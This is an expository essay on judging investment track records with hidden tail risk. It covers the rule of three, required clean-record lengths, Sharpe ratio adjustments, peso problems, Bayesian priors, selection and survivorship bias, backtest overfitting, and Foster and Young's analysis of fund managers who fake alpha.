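The rule comes from medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero or have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an X-ray dye that 167 patients received without a serious reaction. The rule puts the upper bound on its risk at 1.8%, twelve times the older dye's known risk of 0.15%. If the new dye were as risky as the old one,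 there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients would have a serious reaction.

Adding up such bounds exaggerates the danger, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns. For an investor with two independent strategies, each clean for 60 months, the correct upper bound on the sum of the two risks is still about 4.9%, not 9.8%. Two clean records would be very unlikely if both risks were as high as 4.9%.

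### How long a strategy must stay clean

A strategy with usual gain g and rare loss L makes money on average if p is below g/(g + L). To show this at 95% confidence, the upper bound of 3/n must fall below that value, so the number of clean periods must be at least about

n = 3(1 + L/g).

For H the formula gives 363 months, and the exact calculation gives 361, or 30 years. At 99% confidence the requirement rises to 555 months, or 46 years.

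| Strategy | L/g | Clean periods needed | Chance of staying clean that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 120 | 361 months | 2.7% |
| Seller of 200 puts from the earlier example | 68 | 206 months | 18% |
| Doubling at European roulette with 1,023 units | 1,023 | 3,067 cycles, about 6,300 spins | 2.0% |

The test rarely passes a losing strategy, but it also fails most good ones. The seller of puts makes a profit on average, yet four times out of five she is ruined before completing the 361 months. To have an 80% chance of completing them, a strategy with H's gains and losses would need a monthly ruin probability of 0.06%, about a thirteenth of the break-even value. A test's power is the probability that it passes a strategy that really is good. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026) list neglecting power and minimum sample length among five recurring errors in judging investment skill.

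*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives similar results for showing only that p is below 1%. This takes 299 clean trials in a row, and if p is actually 0.5%, the chance of getting them is 22%.

Passing the test also doesn't prove much. Capital Decimation Partners, Lo's imaginary fund that sells puts, gained an average of 3.7% a month for 96 months. If its rare loss wipes out all its capital, the fund needs only 83 clean months to show a positive expected return. But 96 clean months are still consistent with a chance of ruin as high as 3.1% a month, or 31% a year. To show that its expected return also beats the S&P 500's average of 1.4% a month, the fund would need 134 clean months, over three years more than Lo's data cover.

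### Why the usual statistics give no warning

The mean of a sample is an unbiased estimate, which means that its average over all possible samples equals the true mean. Yet a single sample can be far off. If H's owner puts in new capital after each loss, a record of 60 months can look like this:

| Losses in 60 months | Probability | Mean | Standard deviation | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | +1.00 | 0 | undefined |
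| One | 33.2% | −1.02 | 15.5 | −7.6 |
| Two | 9.9% | −3.03 | 21.7 | −5.2 |
| Three or more | 2.2% | −5.05 or lower | 26.4 or higher | −4.1 or closer to zero |
| True values | | −0.21 | 12.0 | −9.8 |

No record of this length has a mean near −0.21. Most have a higher mean, and the rest fall far enough below −0.21 to bring the average across all records back to it. Most records are clean at any length up to 68 months.

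The standard deviation and skewness of a clean record cannot be used to correct its mean, because all three are calculated from returns that don't include the rare loss. The mean is too high and the standard deviation is too low, so the Sharpe ratio, which divides the mean by the standard deviation, is too high.

Estimating p directly from the share of ruinous months does not help either. Lam and Meesena (2026) point out in *Safe Start* that this share will usually be zero for a very rare event. They measure the error relative to p and use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, to find a sufficient sample size. By their formula, estimating H's true 1% to within half its value at 95% confidence would require at most 7,920 months, or 660 years. For a probability of 0.1%, the figure is about ten times as large. These figures are conservative, but even a normal approximation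 would give about a fifth as many months for H, which is more than a century.

### Adjusted Sharpe ratios

A Sharpe ratio from a short record is uncertain even when the strategy has no hidden risk of ruin. In simulations, *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (2026) finds about a one-in-five chance that the true ratio is negative when a three-year record shows an annual ratio of 0.5.

Bailey and López de Prado developed a correction for records with skewed or fat-tailed returns. In *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier* they define the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which estimates how likely it is that the true ratio exceeds some benchmark. Let SR be the observed ratio per period, SR* the benchmark, γ3 the skewness and γ4 the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are that equals 3 for a normal distribution. With n observations, the formula is

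PSR = N[(SR − SR*) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − γ3·SR + (γ4 − 1)·SR²/4)],

where N is the normal probability function from the option formula. Negative skewness and high kurtosis increase the denominator and so lower the confidence. Solving for n gives the minimum track-record length at 95% confidence:

n = 1 + [1 − γ3·SR + (γ4 − 1)·SR²/4] × [1.645/(SR − SR*)]².

López de Prado (2017), in *The Sharp Razor*, considers a fund with two years of monthly returns, an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59, skewness of −2.4 and kurtosis of 10.2. If the returns were normally distributed, the probability that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero would be 98%. After adjusting for skewness and kurtosis, it is 91%, and the fund needs about three years of results to reach 95%.

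The required record can be far longer when the benchmark is close to the observed ratio. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) tested an investment model that seemed to do better than two simpler ones. Establishing that advantage would have taken 117 years of monthly results for the first and 52 years for the second.

The adjustment works well if the skewness and kurtosis are right. For the profitable version of H, with a 0.5% chance of the loss, the true skewness is −14 and the true kurtosis 198. With these values, the formula requires about 2,200 months, or 185 years, to show that the Sharpe ratio is positive.

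But the investor has only the sample values. Suppose H's ordinary gains are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a clean record has a finite Sharpe ratio. The typical clean record then has a monthly ratio of 2, no skewness and a kurtosis of 3. The formula therefore requires 3.03 observations, so four months would be enough. The rule of three requires 30 years, because it allows for an event the record does not contain.

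*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* reports that the corrected methods did better than traditional tests in simulations. One of these methods, the deflated Sharpe ratio (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014), also adjusts for the strategy having been picked as the best of many. All these corrections help when the skewness of returns is visible in the data, but they can't reveal the risk of a rare, large loss from a record that contains no such losses.

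### Losses of unknown size

H's rare loss is always 120 units, and the 30-year requirement depends on that. A clean record provides no information about L, so the investor has to find L elsewhere, such as in the positions or the contract.

Under the fat-tailed version of H described earlier, losses start at 120 units and average 870, and the required clean record grows to 2,608 months, or 217 years. Seeing one loss would not reliably show the investor how large the average loss is, because half of all losses are below 218 units and 90% are below the average. An investor who took a typical first loss as the average would set the break-even probability about four times too high.

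Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, asks how quickly an average becomes reliable under different distributions. He measures reliability by mean absolute error, the typical distance between the average and the true mean. By his calculation, matching the reliability of 30 observations from a normal distribution takes 120 from a Student distribution with a tail exponent of 3, and 543 from a one-sided Pareto distribution with the same exponent. For the Pareto distribution behind the 80/20 pattern, he says it takes more than a billion times as many observations as for the normal distribution.

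These numbers seem too high, because his shortcut formula does not follow from his own definition. The definition scales the distributions so that a single observation has the same mean absolute error under each. The Student distribution then has a standard deviation 1.25 times that of the normal, and the Pareto 1.55 times. The required sample grows with the square of the standard deviation, so about 47 observations are enough for the Student distribution and about 73 for the Pareto.

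When the tail exponent is below 2, the variance is infinite and the classical Sharpe ratio is undefined, as *Levy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (2025) notes, although an investor can still calculate one from any finite record. Halving the error of an average takes four times as much data under a normal distribution, but about 150 times as much with an exponent of 1.16, the value for the 80/20 pattern. Taleb's main point therefore holds for very heavy tails, even if his exact figures do not.

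### A risk that changes

The rule of three assumes that p is the same in every period and that the periods are independent. In markets, dangerous months tend to cluster. Suppose H's ruin probability is 10% a month in one year out of ten, chosen at random, and zero in the other nine. The average is still 1% a month, but the chance of five clean years rises from 55% to 69%. The chance of 30 clean years rises from 2.7% to 11%, so a test designed to pass a losing strategy less than 5% of the time would pass this one more than twice that often. The 360 months are, in effect, only 30 independent observations of whether a year was dangerous.

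The risk can also rise over time, as it did at LJM in the four months before its collapse. LJM's results from 2013 or 2016 came from a much less sensitive portfolio than the one it held in January 2018, so they were weak evidence of the later portfolio's risk.

Risk can rise while a record stays clean. If an option seller takes larger positions to keep up her income in a calm market, each quiet month lengthens her record and lowers the 3/n bound, even though the true p is rising. An observer could see the change only by looking at her current positions.

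### The peso problem

Economists met the same difficulty when they tested whether market prices are reasonable. Mexico kept its currency at 12.5 pesos to the dollar from 1954 until 1976, but traders feared a devaluation, so contracts to exchange pesos at a later date priced them below the official rate. Anyone who compared those prices with the actual exchange rate before 1976 would have concluded that traders made the same mistake year after year. Economists now call it a "peso problem" when prices reflect a possible event that did not occur in the sample. The Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains that a peso problem can make markets look flawed even if they are not.

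An investor could profit from the difference by borrowing dollars and lending pesos. Suppose she gained 4% a year while the exchange rate held and would lose 45% in a devaluation. The break-even formula gives a devaluation probability of 4/49, or 8.2% a year. If traders had estimated this probability correctly, 43% of ten-year samples would contain no devaluation, and in all of them the investor would seem to earn a profit without risk.

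According to GlobalCapital's *Forwards vs Options for the Mexican Peso*, an investor who insured against a devaluation by renewing one-month contracts for two years would have paid nearly 45% of the amount insured. The sellers of that protection had two good years, but those years do not show whether it was overpriced.

The same explanation may apply to other puzzles in finance. Standard models that link asset returns to consumption often fit the data only if investors are implausibly afraid of risk. *Peso Problems in the Estimation of the CCAPM* finds that these estimates are no longer puzzling if investors expected a catastrophe that did not occur during the sample period.

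The danger is that an economist can attribute almost any unexplained profit to the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. The required-length formula limits this explanation. With a gain of 4% and a loss of 45%, 22 clean years, about the length of Mexico's fixed rate, would occur 15% of the time if the prices were fair. For 36 clean years, the chance is below 5%. An economist who still thought the prices were fair would have to argue that the potential loss was larger or that the risk had changed.

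### What the investor believed beforehand

The rule of three uses only the record. Bayesian statistics combines the record with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of p that the investor holds before seeing the data. For a constant ruin probability, a convenient family of priors is the beta distribution, with two parameters a and b. It works as if the investor had already seen a ruinous months in a total of a + b. After n clean months, her estimated chance of ruin in the next one is

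a/(a + b + n).

The choice matters a great deal for H after 60 clean months, when the break-even probability is 0.83%:

| Prior | a | b | Estimated chance of ruin next month | Expected result next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: all values of p equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1.61% | −0.95 |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82% | +0.01 |
| One ruin in 100 earlier months | 1 | 99 | 0.63% | +0.24 |
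| Ten ruins in 1,000 earlier months | 10 | 990 | 0.94% | −0.14 |

Statisticians often use the uniform and Jeffreys priors because they are supposed to add little information, but here they give different answers about whether H makes money. The last two priors also give different answers, even though both start with the correct 1%, because an investor with more earlier experience changes her mind less after five good years. If the record were 600 months with six losses, the uniform prior would give 1.16% and the Jeffreys prior 1.08%, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

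Winkler and colleagues argue that these standard priors are unrealistic when no event has occurred, since each gives half its weight to values of p above 50%. They prefer a prior based on what people already know. For the X-ray dye, they use one with an average risk of 0.15%, similar to the old dye's, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 clean cases, the estimated risk is 0.022%.

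That is a sevenfold reduction based on a record that had a 78% chance of occurring even at the old risk. It results from the shape of their prior, which gives about a two-thirds probability that the new dye's risk is below one in a million. An expert who gave the two original figures might not have intended that. When a record is clean, such a detail can determine the answer, so an investor should check what her prior implies about very small risks as well as its average.

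She also needs to distinguish an upper bound from an estimate. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn, the daughter of one of them, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three gives an upper bound of three false positives in 13,000 tests. If doctors had used this seemingly cautious bound as the actual rate, they would have overstated the risk of a false positive and so understated the baby's chance of having the disorder, putting it at about 2%. Winkler and colleagues estimated a lower false-positive rate, which implied a 5% chance.

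### When a record is too good

If the investor doesn't know what kind of strategy produced the record, a lack of losses can itself be a warning. Strategy S, which has visible swings and a positive expected value, gains in about 60% of months. Its chance of 60 gains in a row is 0.5987^60, or about 4 in 10^14, compared with 55% for H.

By Bayes' rule, the investor multiplies her prior odds in favour of H by the ratio of these probabilities, about 1.3 × 10^13. Even if she had thought S a billion times more likely than H, she should now think H about 13,000 times more likely than S. One year of unbroken gains would multiply the odds in favour of H by about 420.

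Some real-world evidence supports this suspicion. *Trends and Risk Premia* (2017) compares strategies that earn a reward for taking risk, such as selling options or lending in high-interest currencies. The higher a strategy's Sharpe ratio, the more negative its skewness tended to be. Selling S&P 500 options had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 and a skewness of −4.6. Trend following, which buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling, was an exception because its Sharpe ratio and skewness were both positive.

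But the conclusion depends on which alternatives the investor considers. A safe deposit also gains every month. If she starts with a 90% probability for S and 5% each for H and a strategy as safe as a deposit, 60 gains in a row practically eliminate S. The probability of H rises to 35%, and that of the safe strategy to 65%. If she instead starts with 9% for H and 1% for the safe strategy, the probability of H rises to 83%. She would also have to consider false accounts, since a dishonest manager can report gains every month whatever happens to the money.

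Her prior that the strategy is safe should depend on how much it pays. H gains 1 unit a month on 120, or 10% a year. If government bonds pay 4%, she has reason to doubt that anyone is offering 10% without risk. A record of 4% could easily come from a safe investment.

Each additional clean month is only weak evidence for a safe strategy over H, because it multiplies the odds against H by just 1/0.99. It takes 299 clean months, almost 25 years, to multiply those odds by twenty. A list of the fund's current positions could settle the question in an afternoon if it showed, for example, that the manager had sold puts on more shares than the fund could afford to buy.

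## Why ranking by observed average picks hidden tails

Investors usually compare several track records and often choose the one with the highest average return. This favours strategies that have so far been lucky enough to avoid a rare, large loss.

### Choosing among twenty strategies

Suppose an investor has 60 months of results for ten strategies like H, which has a 1% chance of ruin each month, and ten like S, whose results swing visibly around a mean of 0.5. The investor drops any strategy that has been ruined and chooses the one with the highest average from the rest.

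An H has a 0.99^60, or 54.7%, chance of going 60 months without a disaster, and every H that does has an observed average of exactly 1. If disasters strike the ten H's independently, the chance that at least one avoids disaster for all 60 months is 1 − 0.453^10, or 99.96%.

The average of an S over 60 months has a standard deviation of 2/√60, or 0.258. It beats a surviving H only if it exceeds 1, which is 1.94 standard deviations above its mean and has a probability of 2.6%. The probability that all ten S's fall short is 0.9736^10, or 76.5%. At least one H survives with probability 0.9996, so the probability that the winner is an H is 0.9996 × 0.765, which is still 76.5%.

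The winner's true expected result is 0.765 × (−0.21) + 0.235 × 0.5, or −0.04 units a month. If the investor had picked one of the surviving strategies at random, her expected result would have been about +0.25.

The disasters may not be independent. If a single market crash ruins every H at once, either all ten survive or none does, and the chance that an H wins falls to 0.547 × 0.765, or 42%. This is an average over the two cases. After a crash, an S is certain to win, but if the crash has not happened yet, all ten H's are still in the table and one of them wins with probability 76.5%.

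For m strategies of each kind and n months, with independent disasters, the chance that an H wins is

[1 − (1 − 0.99^n)^m] × N(0.25√n)^m,

where N is the normal probability function used earlier. With a shared crash, 0.99^n replaces the expression in square brackets.

| Strategies of each kind | 60 months, independent | 60 months, shared crash | 240 months, independent | 240 months, shared crash |
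|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 50.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 60.9% | 9.0% |
| 30 | 44.8% | 24.5% | 93.9% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 6.9% | 3.8% | 99.5% | 8.9% |

A larger pool contains more S's that might get lucky and more H's that might survive. After 60 months, at least one of ten H's has almost certainly survived, so adding more strategies of both kinds mainly raises the chance that an S ranks first. After 240 months, an S almost never averages more than 1, so a larger pool raises the chance that an H ranks first if disasters are independent.

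A longer record ruins more H's, but it also brings the S averages closer to 0.5, so fewer of them beat 1 by luck. So with ten of each kind and independent disasters, the chance that an H ranks first rises from 76.5% after five years to 94% after ten, then falls to 61% after twenty. If the H's share a crash, that chance never exceeds 42%.

The result is also sensitive to H's usual gain. With independent disasters, an H would win 98% of the time after 60 months if H gained 1.25 units in a clean month instead of 1, but only 16% of the time if it gained 0.75.

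### The optimizer's curse

The highest estimate tends to be too high even when there are no hidden tails. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value will get less than that estimate on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V_i be the estimated value of option i and μ_i its true value. Let c be the option with the highest estimate and b the one that is really best. Then

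V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right-hand one because no option has a higher estimate than c. The last term averages zero because the estimate of b is unbiased, so the disappointment, V_c − μ_c, averages at least zero.

Smith and Winkler calculated the effect for equally good options with independent, normally distributed errors. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates with three options and 1.54 with ten. An investor choosing among ten S's would therefore see a winning average of about 0.90, although the true mean is 0.5. She would be disappointed by 0.40 units a month, but her choice would have lost her nothing, since all ten are equally good. If the pool also included ten H's, the winning record would average 1.02 and the disappointment would be more than 1 unit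 a month.

Large differences in true value normally weaken the curse because they make the best option easier to identify. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment in this case at 0.54 standard deviations, replacing the 0.22 that resulted from an error in their simulation.

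Most five-year records of H are too high by 1.21 units a month, which is more than S's true advantage of 0.71, and the rest are far too low. An advantage of 0.71 is almost three times the standard deviation of S's 60-month average, so it would usually be enough to identify the better strategy if H's estimates had similar errors.

Smith and Winkler also explain why shared errors reduce the disappointment. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks it. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only 50% of the time. A shared crash similarly helps the investor, because no H can survive when the others are ruined.

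### Why shrinking the estimates does not help

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the chooser believed beforehand, giving less weight to noisier estimates. Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the simplest version, the true means of the strategies have a normal prior distribution with mean M and standard deviation τ. A record of n months with average A and measured standard deviation s then gives the adjusted estimate

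M + w(A − M), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²/n).

In a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader illustrates the idea with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled as holding 50 coins. The labels on the other nine are each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins. Someone who allows for the noise will take the box marked 50.

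Companies have a similar problem when they test many changes to a website and launch those that perform best. Mudd (2025) notes that this selection bias grows with the noise in the estimates. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of shrinkage to correct it.

An H with a clean record has a measured standard deviation of 0, which is misleading, so w is 1 and its estimate stays at 1. Suppose the investor knows that the twenty strategies have an average true mean of 0.145, with a standard deviation of 0.355. For an S, with a standard deviation of 2, w is then 0.65. Shrinkage lowers an S with an observed average of 1.1 to 0.77, below every H with a clean record. An S would need an observed average above 1.45 to stay ahead of them. The chance that any of the ten S strategies reaches that is about 0.1%, so shrinkage raises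 the probability that an H wins from 76.5% to more than 99%.

If the investor knew that H's true standard deviation was 12.04, the same formula would reduce H's estimate from 1 to 0.19. A typical S, with an observed average of 0.5, would fall only to 0.38 and so rank above H. The remedy works if she knows the right standard deviation, but she can't get it from H's clean record. Ben-Haim raises a related objection to Smith and Winkler's method when he asks where the chooser would get the probability distributions it needs.

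Ranking by Sharpe ratio has the same fault. An H with no disaster in its record has an infinite Sharpe ratio, so an H ranks first whenever at least one has avoided disaster. If disasters are independent, this happens 99.96% of the time.

### Ruined strategies leave the table

Dropping the ruined strategies doesn't change which one ranks first, because a ruined H has a negative average and would rank below every S anyway. But it removes the clearest warning. On average, about fifteen of the original twenty strategies remain, and none of them has had a large loss. Their observed averages have a mean of about 0.67 units a month, while their true expected results have a mean of 0.25. The mean true expected result for all twenty is 0.145.

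This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group only by the members that are left. In a 1992 article, *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann, Roger Ibbotson and Stephen Ross showed that it can make past performance seem to predict future performance when it does not. A risky fund that survives two periods probably did well in both, so a researcher who sees only survivors may mistake its luck for skill. The surviving H's are a simple example, since each averages 1 in both the first 30 months and the next 30.

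Hedge fund databases are vulnerable to bias because funds choose whether to report. Keeping closed funds' records reduces the bias, but a failing fund can stop reporting before its worst month. If every H did this, each record would still show an average of 1 after the strategy's ruin, and even a database that kept all twenty strategies would contain no large losses.

### Why the top performers may not be the most able

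Early luck, like risk-taking, is a reason to distrust the highest results. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, modelled a game with many rounds in which early luck can lead to further success. The most skilled players tended to finish in a second tier, with high but not exceptional results. Many players at the top had been lucky early on or had taken large risks that paid off. Denrell and Liu therefore advise learning from the second tier.

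*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) uses a simpler model of 50 firms that makes the reason easier to see. Each new firm is equally likely to have a skill of 1 or 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus a luck term that it keeps for life. In each period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%.

When luck follows a normal distribution, the share of highly skilled firms among surviving firms keeps rising. When Denrell and colleagues used a very heavy-tailed distribution, the Student distribution with one degree of freedom, the share rose at first but later fell back to nearly 50%. Firms that had survived 100 periods were therefore less likely to be highly skilled than those that had survived 20.

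When luck follows the heavy-tailed distribution, the odds that a new firm with performance x is highly skilled are (1 + x²)/(1 + (x − 1)²). These odds peak at x = 1.62, where the probability of high skill is 72%. At x = 10 the probability is only 55%, because one extra unit of skill explains very little of such an extreme result. If luck were normally distributed, a performance of 10 would make high skill practically certain.

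When Denrell and colleagues drew new luck in every period, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising under both distributions. H resembles this case because it faces a new risk of ruin each month, and a long enough selection process does remove it. But an investor who picks only the best record may still choose an H when ten or a hundred of them started. Her choice can also be worse than in their model, where the longest survivors are about as skilled as new entrants, because a surviving H has a lower expected result than the S's it beats.

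Denrell and Fang reach a similar conclusion about forecasters in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). Correctly predicting a rare big success can be a sign of poor judgment, because someone who predicts extreme events too readily will sometimes be right.

### Choosing the best of many simulations

An investment firm can try millions of trading rules on the same data without waiting to see which ones survive in real trading. It does this with backtests, which simulate how a rule would have performed on past prices. If 100 worthless rules each have a 5% chance of passing a statistical test, and their results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 99.4%.

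In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015) measure how often the best rule in one sample does worse than the median rule in another. They divide the history into an even number of blocks, choose the best rule on half of them, and rank it on the other half. They repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks, which gives 12,870 combinations with 16 blocks (the paper misprints this as 12,780). The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of combinations in which the chosen rule ranks below the median.

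In one example, the chosen rules had Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3 on the half of the data used to choose them, but about 78% had negative ratios on the other half. The probability of overfitting was 74%. In another example, which used a real investment strategy, only about 3% of the chosen versions lost money on the other half.

Bailey and colleagues prefer this to the common practice of holding back part of the data for a single test. The researcher may already know what happened in the held-back period, and a single test doesn't account for how many rules the researcher tried. Their procedure detects rules that did well by fitting random movements, because those movements do not repeat in the other half.

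The procedure would not detect an H whose record contains no disaster. Such a strategy averages 1 in any set of blocks, so it would almost always rank above the median on the months used to check it. The procedure needs only the simulated results, so it is easy to apply to any trading rule. But every combination comes from the same history, so if that history contains no disaster, none of the tests will include one.

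### When selection favours the sound strategy

Choosing the strategy with the highest average can avoid hidden tails if disasters are frequent enough to appear in the records. With ten strategies of each kind and 60 months of records, an S ranks first more often than not if each H's monthly chance of ruin is above 3.8% and the disasters are independent. With a shared crash, a monthly chance above 0.7% is enough.

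The 3.8% condition is hard to meet. At a 3% monthly chance of ruin, H loses an average of 2.63 units a month, yet an H still wins 63% of the time. Most of the ten have been ruined by then, but only one has to survive for an H to win.

Selection also improves when the records are long enough to span several crises. With a monthly risk of 1%, each H has a 5% chance of surviving 300 months, three times the average wait for ruin. If one crash would ruin all the H's, the chance that an H wins is also at most 5%. If their disasters are independent, an S needs about 270 months to have an even chance of winning when there are ten of each kind, and about 495 months, or 41 years, when there are a hundred of each. The crises must appear in the strategies' own results, so a century of market data doesn't make up for a five-year record.

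An S can win if H's clean gains are small. After 60 months, the best of ten S's is more likely than not to beat a surviving H that gains less than 0.89 units a month. If H gains 0.5 a month, the same as S's mean, it would win only about one time in a thousand. But an option seller whose gains are too small to win can increase them by selling more puts, whether or not she means to mislead anyone, which also increases her risk of ruin.

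The winning H may even be a good investment. If its monthly chance of ruin were the 0.5% considered earlier, its expected gain would be only about 0.1 units less than S's. It would rank first just as often, because a clean record looks the same at either level of risk.

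## Manufactured track records and pay tied to results

In the ranking examples, a losing strategy like H comes first because an investor picks it. Fund managers pick strategies too, and if good results bring them fees, they have a reason to prefer one like H. The economist Raghuram Rajan calls the result "fake alpha", meaning "appearing to create excess returns but actually taking on hidden tail risk" (quoted in Makarov and Plantin, *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, 2015). Rajan (2005) had argued that if investors see only periodic reports, the easiest risks to hide are those that cause severe losses on rare occasions and pay well the rest of the time.

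Morgan Stanley wrote off $9.4 billion in the last quarter of 2007 and raised its bonus pool by 18%, as Rajan noted in *Bankers' pay is deeply flawed* (2008). He proposed holding a large part of each bonus in escrow until the risks had played out. Escrow helps only if it lasts longer than a manager can keep up a false record.

### Copying any sequence of returns

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, calculated how long a manager with no skill can keep one up. Let x be the factor by which a fund beats its benchmark in a year, so x is 1.1 for an excess return of 10%. Their theorem states that an unskilled manager, whom they call a mimic, can copy any sequence x1, x2, …, xT in which no year falls below the benchmark, with probability of at least

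1/(x1 · x2 · … · xT).

The proof uses cash-or-nothing puts, which pay $1 if an index ends below the strike and nothing otherwise. Suppose the mimic has $100 million, the benchmark is government bonds, and interest is zero. He sells 110 million puts at 9.09 cents each and receives $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly what it would owe if the puts paid out. It gains 10% if the index ends at or above the strike and loses everything if the index ends below it. Because the fund can cover the largest possible payment, its broker has no reason to demand more collateral before the puts expire.

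In general, the manager starts with w and sells q puts at a price v, each with a payout of 1. The fund can just cover the total payout if w + vq = q, so q = w/(1 − v). He chooses a strike at which v = 1 − 1/x, which makes q equal to xw. The fund therefore grows to x times its size if the puts expire worthless, and falls to zero if they pay out.

The price v is also the risk-neutral probability of a payout. The actual probability is no higher, because the index rises faster than the safe rate on average. He therefore survives the year with probability at least 1 − v, or 1/x, and multiplying these probabilities over T years gives the theorem. Foster and Young extend the proof to a risky benchmark, such as a share index, by using options that pay out in units of the benchmark.

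The manager accepts a 9.1% chance of ruin each year. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, that is the break-even probability (10/110), so on average his investors neither gain nor lose.

He needs to gamble on only one day a year and can hold bonds on all the others. If the index has a volatility of 20%, a one-day put priced at 9.09 cents has a strike about 1.7% below the market.

### What the copy earns

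Hedge funds often charge "two and twenty", a yearly fee of 2% of the fund plus 20% of any return above a benchmark. Foster and Young compare a mimic with a skilled manager who earns 10% above a safe rate of 5% every year without fail. Her fund grows by a factor of 1.1 × 1.05 = 1.155 before fees. Her yearly fee is 4.4% of the fund's opening value, or 3.8% of its value at the end of the year. (Foster and Young apply the 4.4% to the year-end value by mistake.)

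The mimic collects the same fee in each year he survives. His chance of surviving a year is 1/1.1, and his fund's average value is lower by the same factor, so his average fee is also 3.8% of the fund's average year-end value. On a fund that starts at $100 million and attracts no new money, the skilled manager earns about $74 million in ten years. The mimic earns $42 million on average, compared with $24 million for a manager who charged the same fees and held only bonds.

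The mimic would also attract the same new money as she does until his fund collapses, because their records are identical.

### Four changes to the contract

A high-water mark allows a bonus only when the fund rises above its previous peak, so a manager can't charge twice for the same gain after a loss. The mimic's fund reaches a new peak every year until it has nothing left, so the rule never costs him a bonus.

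If the bonus is deferred, he receives it only when the fund closes. Ten years of returns at 10% above the safe rate would make the fund worth 2.59 times as much as the same money in bonds, so his chance of lasting that long is 1/2.59, or 38.6%. If he does, he receives $43.3 million, so the expected value of the bonus is 38.6% of that, or $16.7 million. Foster and Young call the $43.3 million an expected value, but their formula gives the payment to a manager whose fund has survived.

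| Bonus deferred for | Chance of collecting it | Bonus if collected | Average bonus | Average bonus, discounted at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 62% | $14.4m | $8.9m | $7.0m |
| 10 years | 39% | $43.3m | $16.7m | $10.2m |
| 20 years | 15% | $207m | $30.8m | $11.6m |

Even after discounting, a longer wait slightly increases the manager's average bonus, because the bonus grows faster than his chance of collecting it shrinks. A clawback, which makes a manager return earlier bonuses after a loss, has the same weakness, because he can lose no more than the bonuses he received.

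*Investors Need More Hedge Fund Transparency* (Young, 2008), a letter replying to Rajan, describes a manager who beats the S&P 500 by 5% a year while running a 5% risk each year of losing everything. The manager would have about a 60% chance of collecting a bonus deferred for ten years.

Another proposal is to require the manager to keep his own money in the fund. Suppose the mimic has to invest $10 million. Ignoring interest and fees, after ten years he has a 38.6% chance of holding $25.9 million and otherwise has nothing, for an average of $10 million. The stake makes his position riskier but costs him nothing on average, because the bet is fair. He may also be able to cancel the risk by making the opposite bet in a private account.

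Foster and Young consider penalties the most promising of the four in theory. The manager deposits a sum D and loses it if the fund fails. The deposit has to stay in safe assets, since otherwise it could disappear along with the fund. Let F be his fee if the fund succeeds and P the product of the yearly factors. The mimic succeeds with probability 1/P, so the contract attracts him if

F/P > D(1 − 1/P), or F > D(P − 1).

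A skilled manager could instead invest the deposit herself and gain D(P − 1) for certain, so the contract attracts her only if F > D(P − 1). This is the same condition as for a mimic, so a penalty large enough to keep out every mimic also keeps out every skilled manager.

For a fund of $100 million with a 20% bonus, no management fee and no interest, P is 2.59 and the bonus is $31.9 million. A deposit of $20 million would reduce the mimic's expected profit to zero, because he would gain $12.3 million on average from the bonus and lose the same amount on average from the deposit. But a skilled manager with $20 million could earn the same $31.9 million by trading it herself for ten years, so she would have no reason to accept outside investors' money.

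In *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers*, Foster and Young (2010) use this kind of argument to conclude that no pay scheme based only on past returns can both reward skilled managers and keep unskilled ones out.

### What the theorem assumes

The mimic needs to sell options at fair prices. Trading costs would lower his chance of survival, and so would underpriced options, which Taleb believes are common. If buyers overpay, he survives more often than the theorem guarantees, but then part of his alpha is genuine.

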